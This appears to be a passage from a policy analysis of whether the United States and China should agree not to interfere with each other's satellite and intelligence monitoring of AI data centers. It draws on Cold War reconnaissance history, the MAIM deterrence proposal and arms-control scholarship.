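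The two versions differ most in who approves inspections of suspected sites. In the companion text, an executive council of 15 states approves them by majority vote. In the MIRI draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must consent, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. That makes the non-interference clause more important in the MIRI draft, because each country would have to rely on its own satellites and intercepts whenever the other refused to let inspectors in. The drafters appear to accept this. They expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and the agreement provides for each to run its own effort.

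The draft gives a government that receives a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar request. The drafters hope this is fast enough for the complaining government to wait for a ruling before it acts.

### A promise among many states

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want the promise in a multilateral treaty and think it would be both new and useful. Such a treaty would need its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud use. States will probably do some of that monitoring themselves, so leaving them free to do it would help the inspectorate too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspection rules to need constant revision, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. That seems a good reason to keep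 the clause as general as it was in 1972 and to put any list of protected methods in an annex that the parties can amend.

They also see a weakness in relying on states to complain. They say governments historically have not demanded a formal challenge inspection when a great power backed the suspect. They want unusual patterns in computing to trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make the accusation. A non-interference clause has no such trigger. Only the owner of a jammed satellite can report the jamming, and a small country may prefer to keep quiet.

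A multilateral clause would also benefit its parties unequally, a problem that a treaty between two powers avoids. Few countries have reconnaissance satellites, so the rest would in effect be promising to let others watch them. Some governments raised similar objections while negotiating the nuclear test ban. The MIRI draft's provision on mutual support suggests a remedy, in which states with satellites would share what they see with states that have none, but the draft does not require states to support each other's monitoring.

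### A clause with no limits behind it

All of these proposals have the same problem. MIRI's clause, like the one from 1972, protects only monitoring of compliance with its own agreement. A bare deterrence arrangement such as MAIM sets no limits to monitor, so the same wording would protect nothing if Washington and Beijing added it.

The objection is correct about the wording, but a government can define protected monitoring by something other than a limit. Washington and Moscow came close to doing so in September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war before they had any limits on strategic arms. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement did not forbid interference, but it shows that two rivals can make rules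 about sensors simply because both fear a mistake.

In an AI clause, each side could promise not to interfere with the other's satellites when they observe data centers that draw more than an agreed amount of power. Because the promise would depend on power use, it would also cover undeclared sites, which are the ones a rival most wants to see. Governments would have to agree on the power threshold, and they would argue about satellites that observe a data center and an airbase on the same pass.

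The promise could also refer to notices. MIRI's drafters sketch a hypothetical path to their agreement in which limits come only in the third stage. In the second, the United States and China would give each other confidential annual accounts of their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers, and would announce major training runs in advance. A clause could protect the NTM that each side uses to check those accounts. In MIRI's sequence, the two countries start monitoring AI developments in the first stage but have no written protection for that monitoring until the full agreement. They could make the promise earlier, and they would probably need it most in the early stages, when they would know the least about each other.

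A third possibility is a danger threshold. In a 2026 report on AI systems that automate AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move people and chips to safety research or to applications. IFP does not propose a non-interference clause, but one could protect monitoring used to determine whether a developer has crossed the threshold. However, automated research happens inside a company's computers, where satellites can't observe it. Governments would have to translate the threshold into something visible, such as the size of a site, which leads back to the first option.

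Size is the easiest of the three to write and to check. But all three fit a ban on interference better than a ban on concealment. A government that has accepted no limits gives up fairly little by agreeing to leave its rival's satellites alone. A promise not to hide anything would let the rival see every large project without restraining the rival's own projects in return. If Washington and Beijing negotiated a clause without also agreeing to limits, they would probably have to leave out the concealment ban.

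### Treaty, declaration or matching statements

The legal form matters almost as much as the wording. A treaty article is the firmest option but the hardest to get, because the parties must agree on a subject, define what they are protecting and set up a commission, and the US Senate must approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote.

A treaty also needs rules for leaving. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found that they mainly regulate how a single state may withdraw, and that none has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For an AI treaty, Finke suggests four months' notice. This is roughly how long the fastest frontier data center took to build, and is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice.

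A year's notice of withdrawal is better for monitoring than four months. A state that has given notice is still bound by the non-interference clause until the period ends, so its rivals can keep watching while it prepares. With four months' notice, the clause would lapse at about the time a data center built in a hurry could start work, just when rivals would most want to see it. But Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks may change quickly, and a year's notice might deter some from signing.

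A political declaration only requires the two leaders to agree on a text. The United States and China already made one about AI in 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a later president can drop such a commitment without notice, and Vaynman's point about formal agreements applies less strongly to it.

Declarations can also be hard to verify, though this matters less for a non-interference pledge. CFR notes that a political agreement to keep the New START limits would not let the United States confirm Russian compliance, because there would be no inspections. A non-interference pledge is partly self-verifying, because a satellite's operator learns quickly that someone has blinded it, although finding out who did it can take longer. The declaration does need a named office on each side to take calls about suspected interference.

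Matching unilateral statements require even less. Each government announces its own policy and makes it conditional on the other's behavior. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev cut their short-range nuclear forces this way, with announcements about a week apart and no treaty. Each side could similarly say that it will not interfere with the other's satellite observation of large data centers as long as the other does the same. The method suits governments that do not want to be seen negotiating, and China has shown little interest in formal arms control. But two separately written statements can easily cover different things. If the American statement mentioned signals interception and the Chinese one mentioned only satellites, the two governments would first disagree about what each had promised.

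### The talks now under way

The United States and China have a channel for discussing a promise not to interfere. At the end of September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Donald Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The announcements otherwise match closely, and neither government's description of the dialogue mentions monitoring or verification. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

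Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the agenda includes how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This is close to the 1971 rule, with AI accidents in place of interference with warning systems, and the two governments could add interference to the list of incidents that warrant a warning. They would first have to settle some basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, as late as mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

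IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies the two countries would accept. It also wants American intelligence agencies to use intercepts, human sources, satellite images and supply-chain records to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of chips and what they use them for. If a deal came before the new verification technology was ready, IFP expects these agencies to do much of the work of certifying the other side's compliance. None of the report's 23 recommendations calls for a promise to protect that monitoring. An American government that followed them would spend more on watching China but would still have no written commitment from China not to blind the satellites.

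On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use a wider forum, its 2027 presidency of the G20, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. They do not include a state's own monitoring of its rivals. The closest is independent checks, but these would presumably need the consent of the country being examined, whereas NTM do not. The text is still open, and a sentence on non-interference would fit best beside the commitment to disclose incidents, because governments can use their satellites to check whether others are disclosing what they should.

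## The case that unwritten tolerance is enough

The United States and China could continue monitoring each other's AI programs without ever agreeing in writing not to interfere. For more than a decade before 1972, American satellites photographed the Soviet Union with no treaty clause to protect them, and by 1962 Soviet satellites were photographing the United States. The strategists who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect governments to manage without such a clause again, at least at first.

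### Spying as the lowest rung

Hendrycks and colleagues expect shared recognition of the danger to take the place of a treaty. They want governments to make clear in advance how seriously they take each kind of hostile act, so that a small incident does not grow into a war, and they sketch an example escalation ladder.

| Rung, from the bottom | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's internal messages, its employees' devices and its buildings |
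| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

Under this scheme, if Chinese counterintelligence found American hackers reading a developer's messages, Beijing would treat it as ordinary spying, not the start of an attack. Stealing a model's weights ranks one level higher, with sabotage, although the thieves might use the same access as the spies.

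Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments will do this monitoring with or without an agreement. They write that people in intelligence "do not need much excuse to spy on rival AI development", because spying on a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. They also defend vague, unwritten rules in general. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because a rival would have had little reason to black out the United States outside a war. They argue more convincingly that norms can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

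Neither paper rejects agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect deterrence to motivate states to accept these measures, since states will not rush into inspections without a strong reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings, modeled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centers. They would put this promise to keep data centers vulnerable in writing but leave much of the monitoring to custom.

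The ladder deals with whether spying will start a fight, not whether the watched state will let the spying succeed. A government can regard espionage as routine and still arrest the agents, patch the phones and dazzle the satellite. The arms treaties went further than tolerance and required each side to leave the other's sensors working. MAIM needs something similar. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken escalation, though they blame the race for superintelligence and not their own proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge governments to protect model weights from terrorists, but better security at the labs would shut out rival intelligence services as well.

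### Balloons, aircraft and satellites

Early in the Cold War, states sometimes tolerated reconnaissance and sometimes interfered with it. In the mid-1950s the US Air Force floated 516 camera balloons over the Soviet Union. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how Soviet fighters shot many of them down at dusk, when the balloons sank, and how winds carried others off course. The Americans recovered 54, of which 34 had useful pictures.

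In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the idea as an espionage plot, and Eisenhower sent the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) recounts that Soviet radar tracked the flights from the start and that Moscow protested. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down, and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Neither government treated the flights as a cause for war, so in MAIM's terms the spying stayed on the lowest rung of the escalation ladder, but the Soviet military still stopped the flights as soon as it could.

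Leaders treated satellites differently from spy planes. At the Paris summit in May 1960, Charles de Gaulle told Khrushchev that Soviet satellites were probably crossing France every day without permission, and that he was not making a fuss about it. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about craft with a man in them. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. The CIA was then close to getting its first pictures from CORONA, a satellite that dropped its film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in mid-air. On 20 August 1960, the front page of *The New York Times* carried two seemingly unrelated stories, one on the prison sentence of the U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers and one on the recovery of a space capsule, which held the first CORONA photographs of the Soviet Union.

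The Soviet Union had already weakened its own legal case. A RAND study had warned in 1950 that Soviet leaders would see reconnaissance satellites as a grave violation of sovereignty, and had urged Washington to prepare the political ground. Eisenhower's administration planned to set a precedent for flying over other countries by launching a scientific satellite first, but Moscow set it with Sputnik in October 1957. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, one of Eisenhower's advisers remarked that the Soviets had unintentionally done the Americans "a good turn".

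Moscow objected in public for several more years. In 1962 it gave the United Nations a draft declaration that called collecting intelligence by satellite incompatible with humanity's aims in space (Gleason and Riesbeck, Aerospace Corporation, 2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* summarized the Soviet legal argument in October 1963. The Soviets argued that because their country would never start a war, any system for watching it must serve an attack on it, and that photographing its territory from orbit was always espionage. Beijing could make the same argument about American satellites over its data centers, with more justification, since MAIM relies on an open threat of attack.

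Khrushchev had privately stopped objecting to satellite photography. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had seen Soviet satellite pictures of airfields and factories, and that a country could always conceal essential information. A year later he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that he assumed the Americans were photographing the Soviet Union just as the Soviets were photographing them. In May 1964 he told the journalist Drew Pearson that he would be delighted to swap pictures with Lyndon Johnson, but he also warned that the two countries would clash if American aircraft kept flying over Cuba.

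Soviet diplomats were still asking the UN for an explicit ban on satellite reconnaissance in September 1963, but the declaration on outer space that the General Assembly adopted that December doesn't include one. According to *Soviet Outer Space Policy*, a memorandum from the State Department's intelligence bureau, Moscow had privately accepted satellite reconnaissance "as a fact of life" without publicly acknowledging that it was legal. The bureau's director, Thomas Hughes, thought Moscow might be saving that acknowledgment to use in bargaining. By January 1964 another senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, had concluded that satellite reconnaissance was within international norms in practice, though not in law.

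The law partly caught up in 1967, when the Outer Space Treaty made space free for every state to use. The treaty does not mention reconnaissance, and it only requires a state to consult first if it expects its activities to interfere with another's. American and Soviet satellites now had a right to be overhead, but neither government had promised not to interfere with them.

### Why Moscow put up with it

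In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this arrangement a "reconnaissance satellite regime" and stressed its importance to stable relations between the superpowers. Muszyński-Sulima points out that Gaddis was writing before the United States declassified CORONA and relied on Samos, a short-lived program that produced no serious intelligence. Later historians have much better American documents, but the Soviet archives are still mostly closed, so explanations of Soviet motives depend largely on what Soviet officials told foreigners and on what Americans guessed.

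One explanation for the end of the Soviet protests is that Moscow wanted to protect its own satellites. Muszyński-Sulima dates the end of the protests to 1963, when Moscow launched its first reconnaissance satellite. But Khrushchev was describing Soviet satellite pictures in July 1962, more than a year before his diplomats asked the UN for a ban, so owning satellites did not end the objections at once. The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* gives a version that fits the dates better. The agency noted a significant shift in Soviet tactics and thought it came partly from experience, after a year in which Moscow had launched many recoverable satellites. Soviet officials may have needed that year to learn what the pictures were worth. The Americans knew about the Soviet program by then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of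 Soviet Spysat Images*, the director of the CIA said the agency had good reproductions of the Soviet pictures.

Moscow also had few alternatives to tolerance. The RAND study had predicted that American satellites would fly too high to shoot down, at least initially, leaving the Soviet Union to choose between protests, attacks on ground stations and total war. According to Sislin and Caddell, the Soviets could not even track the satellites at first. If Moscow tolerated the satellites mainly because it could not stop them, its restraint in the early 1960s is weak evidence of how a state behaves once it can interfere, and the U-2 is better evidence.

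Khrushchev seems to have underrated the satellites as well. He told Thompson that they could not show what factories produced. But analysts could use the pictures to count missiles. Early in 1960 the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 long-range missiles in 1961. After the first CORONA pictures it cut the estimate to 10 to 25, and by 1962 analysts had found only six. The pictures exposed a Soviet weakness that Khrushchev had good reason to hide.

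Secrecy made it easier for each side to tolerate the other's satellites. The United States did not publicly admit that it had photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978. The UN kept a register of launches from 1962, but governments could leave out what a satellite was for. Muszyński-Sulima argues that this let each side know about the other's satellites without the embarrassment of admitting that a rival could see into its territory. That could be harder to repeat with AI. Companies sell satellite pictures of data centers to anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack the other's projects to be common knowledge. A government may find it awkward to stay silent about satellites that its rival has publicly linked to sabotage.

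Sislin and Caddell's explanation is that both powers expected to gain more from free access to space than they would lose, and that these two powers set the rules. They also argue that norms restrain spying most when there is a clear precedent against it and the victim can detect it and identify the culprit. On this account, states are likely to tolerate satellites that observe data centers, because they have tolerated satellites for sixty years. Breaking into a developer's network is closer to flying a U-2, since it is a crime in most countries and the defender can often stop an intrusion once it is found. If the victim tolerates an intrusion only because it doesn't know about it, that tolerance ends when it finds out.

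### Restraint when both sides could attack

The Soviet Union began testing a satellite interceptor in 1968, and the United States already had a rudimentary anti-satellite weapon, so restraint was now a choice for both sides. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner, the Americans had learned that a nuclear explosion in space would damage their own satellites as well as Soviet ones. The Nixon administration judged that the Soviet interceptor was not an immediate threat and that a large American program might only provoke the Soviets to build a better interceptor. It protected American satellites and cut research on non-nuclear weapons against Soviet ones. When the Soviets stopped testing in 1971, Washington took it as a sign that they accepted mutual restraint.

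The two governments had also reached an informal understanding on interference before they wrote the clause. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes an American record of the talks that ended in Helsinki in December 1970, about seventeen months before the ABM Treaty. The record notes an implied "understanding" that neither side would interfere with the other's national means or depart from established construction practices to hide things.

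Even so, several of the parties wanted more than an unwritten understanding. In late 1970 the French press reported that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had no sign of this, but the reports worried NATO governments, which feared that the coming agreement might lack a specific clause on interference. In early 1972, with a treaty nearly finished, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree to a further statement that current reconnaissance practices were legal. Harold Coyle, the officer who followed the talks for the NRO, recorded their fear that Moscow might later challenge satellites or ground stations in third countries without it. The CIA and the State Department preferred no formal statement.

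The clearest evidence for unwritten tolerance comes from only about four years, 1968 to 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union could both attack satellites and neither had promised not to. That evidence covers only one pair of countries, whose relations were improving. A 1972 treaty clause barred interference, so later restraint could be due to the clause, to habit or to fear.

The two sides' conduct after 1972 supports the informal view in one respect. Although the clause covered only treaty monitoring, Gleason and Riesbeck write that the two countries extended it in practice to nearly all of each other's military and intelligence satellites, partly because neither would say which ones counted. Most of the protection therefore rested on custom. However, the Soviet side never fully accepted this wider protection in principle. As late as 1979, a scholar at the Soviet Academy of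 Sciences argued that collection beyond treaty monitoring was unlawful.

The custom of leaving each other's satellites alone also held while anti-satellite weapons improved. The Soviets resumed testing in the mid-1970s and carried out thirteen tests over six years, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy. In 1985 the United States shot down one of its own aging weather satellites. Neither side ever used such a weapon on the other's satellites, even in the tensest years of the 1980s.

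Mutual vulnerability could explain nearly all of this tolerance. Both countries used satellites to count missiles and to warn of an attack, and blinding a rival could have looked like the first move of a nuclear war. Gallagher and Steinbruner think the informal rules worked reasonably well while the superpowers had most of the satellites and used them mainly to keep deterrence stable. The rules came under strain as satellites became more useful in war, because a satellite that helps find targets is worth more to its owner and is more tempting for the other side to attack. In 1976 the United States launched the KH-11, its first reconnaissance satellite to send pictures in real time, and the Soviets resumed their anti-satellite tests at about the same time.

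For AI, this suggests that custom will protect a satellite best if the watched state also depends on satellites and believes that this one is only watching. The United States and China both depend on satellites, but MAIM makes it harder for each to believe that the other's are only watching.

### Lasers and jammers

States can interfere with a satellite without destroying it, and they have done so with and without a treaty clause against it. In November 2021, while New START was in force, General David Thompson, then the second most senior officer in the US Space Force, told *The Washington Post* that American satellites faced "reversible attacks" every day. He said both Russia and China used lasers, jammers and cyberattacks, but would not say whether either had done lasting damage. His remarks do not prove that Russia broke the treaty, because he did not say which satellites were affected,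 and jamming a communications link breaches no promise about verification.

China has never been bound by a non-interference clause in force. In 2006 Donald Kerr, then director of the NRO, confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated an American satellite and said it had done no material damage. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. China had shown that it could dazzle or destroy a reconnaissance satellite, but there is no public evidence that it has ever destroyed another country's.

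The public record probably understates how much interference there is. Gleason and Riesbeck reported in 2020 that Washington had a policy of not publicly naming those who interfered with its satellites. Officials worried that an accusation would reveal what American technology could detect, and that other governments would criticize them. Gleason and Riesbeck suggest changing the policy, as governments have done with cyberattacks, because public blame would strengthen the norm. An unwritten rule needs this more than a treaty does, because other states cannot tell that the rule exists if nobody complains when a state breaks it.

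From what is public, Russia under the clause and China without it have behaved much alike, harassing American satellites without destroying any. This suggests that a clause does little to prevent low-level interference, which supports the case for relying on tolerance. But tolerance also allows steady harassment, and a laser that dazzles a camera for a few minutes on each pass might be enough to hide a delivery of chips.

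### Forecasts for a world without the clause

Since New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have also been relying on tolerance. Gleason and Riesbeck had described this as one of four possible futures, along with a new bilateral agreement, a wider agreement among many states, and a collapse in which both countries interfere routinely even in peacetime. In the tolerance scenario, Washington and Moscow separately decide that interference is against their interests, and the number of incidents stays about the same. Gleason and Riesbeck still expected space to become marginally less stable, partly because China and others might feel freer to interfere once the two leading space powers had dropped their formal restraint.

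Sean Wilson, a former director of international space policy at the White House, forecast in CSIS's *A New Era*, published after the treaty expired, that Russia and China would behave differently from each other. The United States and China invest the most in space and have the most to lose from reckless behavior there, so Wilson sees room for an understanding on interference with sensitive satellites. Russia, whose space industry is shrinking, has less to lose and could become a spoiler. American intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. If Wilson is right, restraint depends on what each country has at stake in orbit, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are the most likely to show it.

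Outsiders cannot easily judge which forecast is coming true. If the American government keeps quiet about lasers and jammers, the public would see little evidence of an increase, and ten months is a short time to see a pattern.

Gleason and Riesbeck also thought the effects of losing the clause would show mainly in a crisis. Under a treaty, an officer who wants to jam a rival's satellite has to wait while military lawyers check whether the treaty allows it. Without a treaty, there is no such wait, and the two sides lose the regular meetings where they could have raised the matter. Under MAIM, the rival might be using that satellite to watch a data center while deciding whether to attack it.

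## The case that the treaty model does not fit AI

Washington and Beijing would be treating AI projects somewhat like missile fields, whether they wrote down a promise of non-interference or relied on custom. Some scholars doubt the comparison holds. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. More specific objections concern what monitoring reveals, how far AI mixes civilian and military work, what the leading country has to gain, and whether threats of sabotage can keep the peace.

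### Why rivals rarely agree to be watched

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections that would reassure one government can endanger the other. Rivals could often save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like. However, inspectors checking for banned weapons may also see where a base is weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

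The need for inspections can block a deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China agrees not to run a certain kind of AI project, and the United States checks. China would gain 30 points by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, so it will comply only if the chance of being caught is above 60 percent. American satellites and intercepts would catch it 30 percent of the time, so China has to admit inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn how the site's power and cooling systems are laid out, which would help the United States sabotage the site.

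Without the inspectors' reports, an attack would leave the United States 20 points worse off than keeping the agreement. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection makes an attack 5 points more attractive, attacking is the better choice for the United States only when detection passes 70 percent, and the two governments can agree on any level of access that gives 60 to 70 percent detection. If the same increase in detection makes an attack 10 points more attractive, attacking becomes the better choice above 50 percent. The Americans need at least 60 percent, so no level of access is both enough for them and safe for the Chinese. The two countries then race, although both would have preferred the agreement.

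Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this, and two of their results bear on AI. If each state's own intelligence is good enough to catch cheating, rivals can make a deal without inspectors. And if inspections revealed nothing of military use, rivals could always make a deal, however large the prize. With good enough monitoring, a cheater would face the same response as it would without an agreement, so both sides might as well save the cost of the race. A bigger prize requires closer monitoring, which makes any leak worse. But on this account, an AI system's great power does not by itself rule out an agreement.

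The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, and France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which they could check through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

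This history is more encouraging for a non-interference promise than it looks. States could monitor warships and missile silos with their own intelligence, which the non-interference clause exists to protect. A government that leaves a rival's satellites alone gives away much less than one that admits inspectors, but it still gives something away. Coe and Vaynman count allowing overhead surveillance as a form of cooperation, alongside inspections. That concession may matter more for AI, because a large data center is a soft target, whereas a hardened silo was not easy to destroy even after it had been photographed.

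Jane Vaynman, the former State Department adviser who defends formal commitments, argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can sometimes help rivals get past the trade-off. Upheaval makes agreements possible because it leaves each side less sure of what the other will do. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China, which mostly tolerate each other's satellites without a treaty, seem closer to having an informal understanding. If so, a short written promise with little inspection might be possible after a change of leader in either country.

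### Silos, fermenters and data centers

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales and compares the ratings with the record of arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. A rival needs a closer look to catch cheating when distinguishability is low, and that closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

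| Military and civilian versions | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Rivals could verify limits without inspecting for disguised missiles. | Warships and aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted access. |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive inspections, which revealed little about their other forces. | Drones and cyber weapons. Almost every attempt at an agreement failed. |

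Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control.

Missiles, too, were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s new missiles were going into remote underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the agreements of 1972 followed.

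Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the change to America's growing ability to monitor Soviet missiles on its own. Both developments probably helped, but they imply different remedies for AI. If better satellites mattered more, better sensors and AI analysis might also make data centers easier to monitor. If Soviet construction choices mattered more, governments would have to build their AI sites so that outsiders can tell what they are for.

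Biotechnology is hard to verify. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no international verification system. Daley adds that the technology was only part of the reason, because negotiators also disagreed over export controls and biodefense.

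Daley places large AI data centers between the silo and the fermenter. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is large, fixed and visible to rivals, and it depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also show how fast the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its military.

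Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they put AI itself in the dead zone and reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces, but anyone verifying a leading AI model would probably need to see its algorithms and training data, which may also have military value.

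The best reply is that their verdict concerns limits on AI models, whereas a non-interference clause protects sensors that mostly observe buildings. Negotiators could set limits on features the sensors can see, as they did in 1972 when they restricted the location and direction of radars. But a worried rival wants to know a data center's purpose, and its size is a poor guide to that.

As a remedy, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel". The leading states and companies would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and would sell military AI only to countries that adopt the same rules. Some of these differences could be detectable from outside, so a non-interference clause would have more to protect. But the cartel would do little about what MAIM's supporters fear most, an attempt to build superintelligence,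 which could well begin inside a commercial company on ordinary commercial chips.

### A leader with nothing to gain

Daley also observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. AI may offer no such basis. If the leading country expects a decisive and lasting advantage, letting its rival see the breakthrough coming can only weaken that advantage. The leader would therefore have no incentive to take part in monitoring, though its rival would welcome it.

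Arms control agreements have never required strict equality. The Interim Agreement of 1972, which contained a non-interference clause, left the Soviet Union with more land-based missile launchers than the United States. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements questions the assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry, and finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. But neither superpower could have escaped destruction in a nuclear war in 1972, whereas Daley worries about a leader who expects to escape any comparable danger.

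The objection therefore depends on whether governments believe in a lasting monopoly. Vaynman and Volpe do not expect one. Their 2025 chapter assumes that the United States and China will reach major milestones at about the same time, and cites DeepSeek's competitive models as evidence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country that falls behind might catch up by stealing the leader's model. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, not on being first across a fixed threshold, and that China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its systems stay nearly as good as America's.

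One of MAIM's authors accepted this in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, but added that if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capabilities. The leader could then reasonably expect its advantage to last, which would weaken the case for parity just when the laggard most wanted to see what the leader was doing.

Even a confident leader might want its rival to see some things. If the rival can sabotage the leader's data centers, the leader gains by showing that a new site serves ordinary customers. A leader might also accept concessions for holding back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that could arm does so if the concessions are worth at least as much to it as racing. But a country that expected to win nearly everything would demand nearly everything, so concessions work only while the outcome is in doubt.

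Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each country. If both governments agreed with this argument, Daley's objection would disappear, but their level of investment suggests that they don't yet. A non-interference promise would probably be easiest to reach while neither side is sure of staying ahead, which is also when it would do the most good.

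### How fear of spying raises the price of trust

If both governments want some warning of each other's progress, they could make the kind of limited agreement Daley imagines. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

If China, for example, worried that the records revealed too much and handed over less, the Americans would be less sure that it was complying. American opponents would cite this uncertainty as proof that nobody could verify the agreement, and would demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard would take more intrusive access, giving China more reason to fear spying and restrict the data further. Daley's central claim is that these familiar problems aggravate one another, so that progress on one can make another worse.

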